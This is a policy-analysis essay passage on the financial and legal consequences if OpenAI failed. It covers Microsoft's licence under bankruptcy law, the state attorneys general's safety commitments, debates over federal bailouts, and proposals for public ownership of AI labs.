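Microsoft got a 27% stake in OpenAI's for-profit company when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). New shares issued since then have probably reduced that percentage. If OpenAI fails, Microsoft's licence to its technology may matter more than the stake, because shareholders are usually the last to be paid.

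Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that OpenAI develops after reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI). Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods last until 2030 or until a panel verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first, Fortune reports. The companies treated model weights as separate from research methods, so Microsoft's rights to the weights last until 2032. The companies may have changed some of these terms since.

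If OpenAI went bankrupt, it might want to reject the licence so that it could sell someone else exclusive rights to the models. Section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code limits this by letting the licensee either treat the licence as over and claim damages, or keep its rights to the technology as they stood when the bankruptcy began. Congress added the section in 1988, after a federal appeals court had let a bankrupt company end another firm's right to use its technology by rejecting the licence.

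If Microsoft chose to keep its rights, it would have to go on paying any royalties and give up the right to deduct damages from them. OpenAI would have to hand over anything the contract entitled Microsoft to and let it use the technology, but would no longer have to provide support or develop new models. Until 2032, Microsoft would therefore have the models that existed on the filing date, although newer ones would probably overtake them long before then.

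Section 365(n) covers trade secrets, patents and copyrights but not every kind of valuable information. It is unclear whether copyright protects model weights, because a training process produces them rather than a human author, but they are probably trade secrets as long as OpenAI and its licensees keep them confidential. Courts have also disagreed about whether a sale free of other interests can remove a licensee's rights. In 2014 a New Jersey bankruptcy court held, in a case about the bakery chain Crumbs, that such a sale couldn't remove those rights without the licensees' consent. Judges in Delaware don't have to follow that decision, but Microsoft would object to losing its licence.

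So the technology could survive OpenAI without a rescue. Microsoft presumably already has copies of the models, because it runs them on Azure, and it has the computers to serve at least some of OpenAI's customers. It would also need people to develop the models further, and if it hired OpenAI's researchers, it would have most of what it got from Inflection without buying a new licence. OpenAI's investors would get no licence fee from such a deal, so they would have a stronger reason to sue than Inflection's did.

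The licence would also make it easier for a government to refuse a rescue. In the earlier example of a lab with no buyer, a chaotic closure would mean a loss of 6 for the government, and under Nash's rule it got conditions worth only 2 out of 10. If Microsoft could keep enough services running to reduce that loss to 2, the government's share would rise to 4. But the licence would lower the price of the weights at auction, because no other buyer could have them exclusively.

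### The conditions that Delaware and California obtained

The attorneys general of Delaware and California got safety commitments from OpenAI in 2025 without offering it any money. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit. It needed the two officials not to object, because they oversee the charitable assets of its nonprofit parent. An objection could have reduced OpenAI's funding, because SoftBank had said that the $40 billion round it was leading could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year.

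The main commitments were:

- On safety and security, the for-profit company's board must consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' financial interests or any other interest, according to the agreement published by the California Attorney General (2025).
- The nonprofit appoints and removes the for-profit company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a product, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports.
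- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the safety committee's chair, would not sit on the for-profit board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general would also get advance notice of significant changes in governance.

The power to stop a release goes further than anything the states obtained from Character.AI, but it belongs to OpenAI's own nonprofit rather than to a public official. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes a critic, Weissman, who calls the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. If the two boards share most of their members, the nonprofit may be reluctant to stop a product the company needs to sell.

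The attorneys general have said they will enforce the agreements. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, quotes Delaware's Kathleen Jennings as saying her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". But a failing lab might sell its weights before a court ruled on a lawsuit.

Whether the commitments would bind a buyer depends on what it bought.

| What happens | Probable effect on the commitments |
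|---|---|
| An investor buys new shares | They continue, unless the nonprofit gives up control |
| A buyer merges with the company | They could end, but the buyer would have to deal with the nonprofit and probably the attorneys general |
| A buyer gets the weights in a court sale | They don't bind the buyer unless it accepts them or the judge includes them in the order |
| A rival hires the staff | They don't follow the staff |
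| Microsoft keeps using its licensed copy | They don't bind Microsoft |

A merger is the most promising alternative for the states. The nonprofit holds a special class of shares with the power to choose the board, and OpenAI's charter protects those shares against harmful changes, including any made through a merger. Before agreeing to a merger, the nonprofit could demand that the buyer keep the safety committee. If the nonprofit gave up its control for too little in return, the attorneys general could argue that it had wasted a charitable asset.

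A court sale would weaken the position of the attorneys general. California's agreement is with the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., and a buyer of the for-profit company's weights wouldn't be a party to it. The Bankruptcy Code requires a bankrupt nonprofit to follow state charity law when it transfers property, but that rule generally doesn't cover commercial companies. If only OpenAI's for-profit arm filed for bankruptcy, the attorneys general probably couldn't use the rule directly.

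OpenAI's charter might still help its directors choose a safer bidder over a richer one, which Character.AI's directors had little basis for doing. OpenAI's directors could say that the security of the weights is a safety matter, on which the charter requires them to consider only the company's mission. Creditors would reply that directors in bankruptcy must get the best price regardless of the charter. No court is known to have decided such a dispute. A judge might accept a slightly lower offer from a more secure buyer, but probably not one that cost the creditors billions.

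### The backstop dispute

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for investment in AI infrastructure. Such a guarantee would make borrowing cheaper, because lenders would expect the government to pay if the borrower couldn't. According to the Open Markets Institute, she cited AI's economic importance and the need to stay ahead of China, then withdrew the remark after a public outcry. Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

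David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI. The country had at least five major frontier labs, he wrote, and "if one fails, others will take its place." That is plausible if OpenAI fails while the rest of the industry is healthy. Anthropic has ample cash, and rivals could hire OpenAI's engineers and rent its unused chips. Most businesses could move their software to other models, though it would take time.

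Sacks's reply is less convincing if all the labs are short of money. Horowitz cites an International Monetary Fund count of 14 disclosed deals since 2023 in which AI companies financed one another or their customers, involving about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt. Because of such deals, OpenAI's failure might damage the suppliers its rivals depend on. Sacks himself may also find it hard to let a large lab fail, since he wrote a few weeks after his reply that AI investment accounted for half of GDP growth and that "a reversal would risk recession".

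The administration's record is mixed. In 2026 it considered taking over Spirit Airlines but couldn't reach a deal, and the airline closed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *On public ownership in AI, Trump and Bernie Sanders find common ground* (2026). But in November, President Trump intervened to have Nvidia's board reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned over a scandal. Nvidia's value rose by nearly $1 trillion in a day, and the former labour secretary Robert Reich said it had been "deemed too big to fail", as Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026) reports. The intervention wasn't a public rescue, since it involved no public money, but it may encourage OpenAI's creditors to expect help if AI shares fall sharply.

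### The case against bailouts

The Open Markets Institute opposes any bailout. Matthew Scherer, writing for the institute, argues that the industry is neither strategically important nor vital to the economy, and that governments should deal with the effects of a crash in other ways. If officials believed this, they could bargain hard with OpenAI. But if they refused to rescue it, its technology and staff would most likely go to the technology giants that the institute already considers too powerful. Strict merger review could block these companies from buying OpenAI, but it would be less able to stop them from hiring its staff.

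The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* claims that a bailout has already begun. It cites federal investments in AI companies, tax breaks for data centres, help with foreign sales, and a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will supply Microsoft. The word "bailout" doesn't fit some of these well, because most of the companies weren't in danger of collapse. Still, subsidies can improve a lab's finances without imposing safety conditions, and money the government has already paid gives it little leverage later, as with A123's grant.

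### Turning failed assets into public ones

Ramzanali wants Congress to turn stranded data centres into a public cloud. The government would mostly be buying from cloud companies and their lenders, not from OpenAI, and prices would be low only after a crash. It wouldn't get OpenAI's model weights or researchers, but it could require labs that rent its chips to accept outside testing or meet security standards. That would give it influence over labs short of computing power, but only while they stayed customers and couldn't rent equally cheap chips elsewhere.

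He also proposes separating AI models from data centres, as the 1933 Glass–Steagall Act separated commercial from investment banking. If such a law stopped cloud companies from owning AI labs, Microsoft, Google and Amazon could not buy OpenAI. OpenAI would then have worse alternatives, so it would be more likely to ask a government for a rescue, and the government could ask for more in return.

Schneier and Sanders propose that the government take over OpenAI and Anthropic if the markets reject them. It would run model development like a national laboratory and the computers like a public utility. They note that Congress already oversees about $200 billion of research and development. OpenAI's expected cash burn for 2026 is more than a fifth of that, though a public lab could spend less by training fewer models.

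Their plan offers nothing to executives and investors, so OpenAI's owners would prefer almost any private deal. To get the company, the government would have to outbid private buyers in court, or pass a law to take it and pay the fair compensation the Constitution requires. In a crash, it might face few other bidders. If the government did acquire OpenAI, Microsoft would probably keep its licence and could hire away the new agency's staff, but the government could set safety rules for the lab directly, without offering concessions in return.

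### A government stake before any crisis

In 2026 the Trump administration discussed taking shares in leading AI companies while they were still valuable. Altman had first suggested the idea in 2025, according to Quartz. The companies would donate shares to a public fund, which would pay its returns to citizens. In July OpenAI was considering giving the government 5% of the company, according to *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (Chivers, 2026). The stake would be worth $62.5 billion at November's valuation.

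Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own 50% of the largest AI companies, with board seats and votes. The Los Angeles Times reports that Altman told him he supported public ownership, but not at that level. A donated 5% stake might improve OpenAI's relations with the administration without giving officials any power over its models. Under Sanders's plan, the public's directors could press for outside tests even when the company didn't need money. But they might also want higher profits for the fund, and testing can delay a product.

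Senator Elizabeth Warren objects that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have reason to rescue the company and regulate it gently. In January 2026 she wrote to Altman to ask when OpenAI would seek a taxpayer bailout and how it would meet its spending commitments, according to her office's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026). An earlier letter, in the Senate Banking Committee's files, suggests that OpenAI may be trying to entangle itself with the government and the economy so that officials have no choice but to help.

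The bargaining model supports her concern. When Microsoft kept some services running, the government stood to lose 2 from a failure and got conditions worth 4 under Nash's rule. If it also held shares that would lose 2 in a collapse, its total loss would be 4, and it would get conditions worth only 3. A stake with voting rights could make up for this by letting the government impose some conditions before a crisis, but one that paid only dividends couldn't, and it would probably be worth least when the government was deciding whether to rescue the company.
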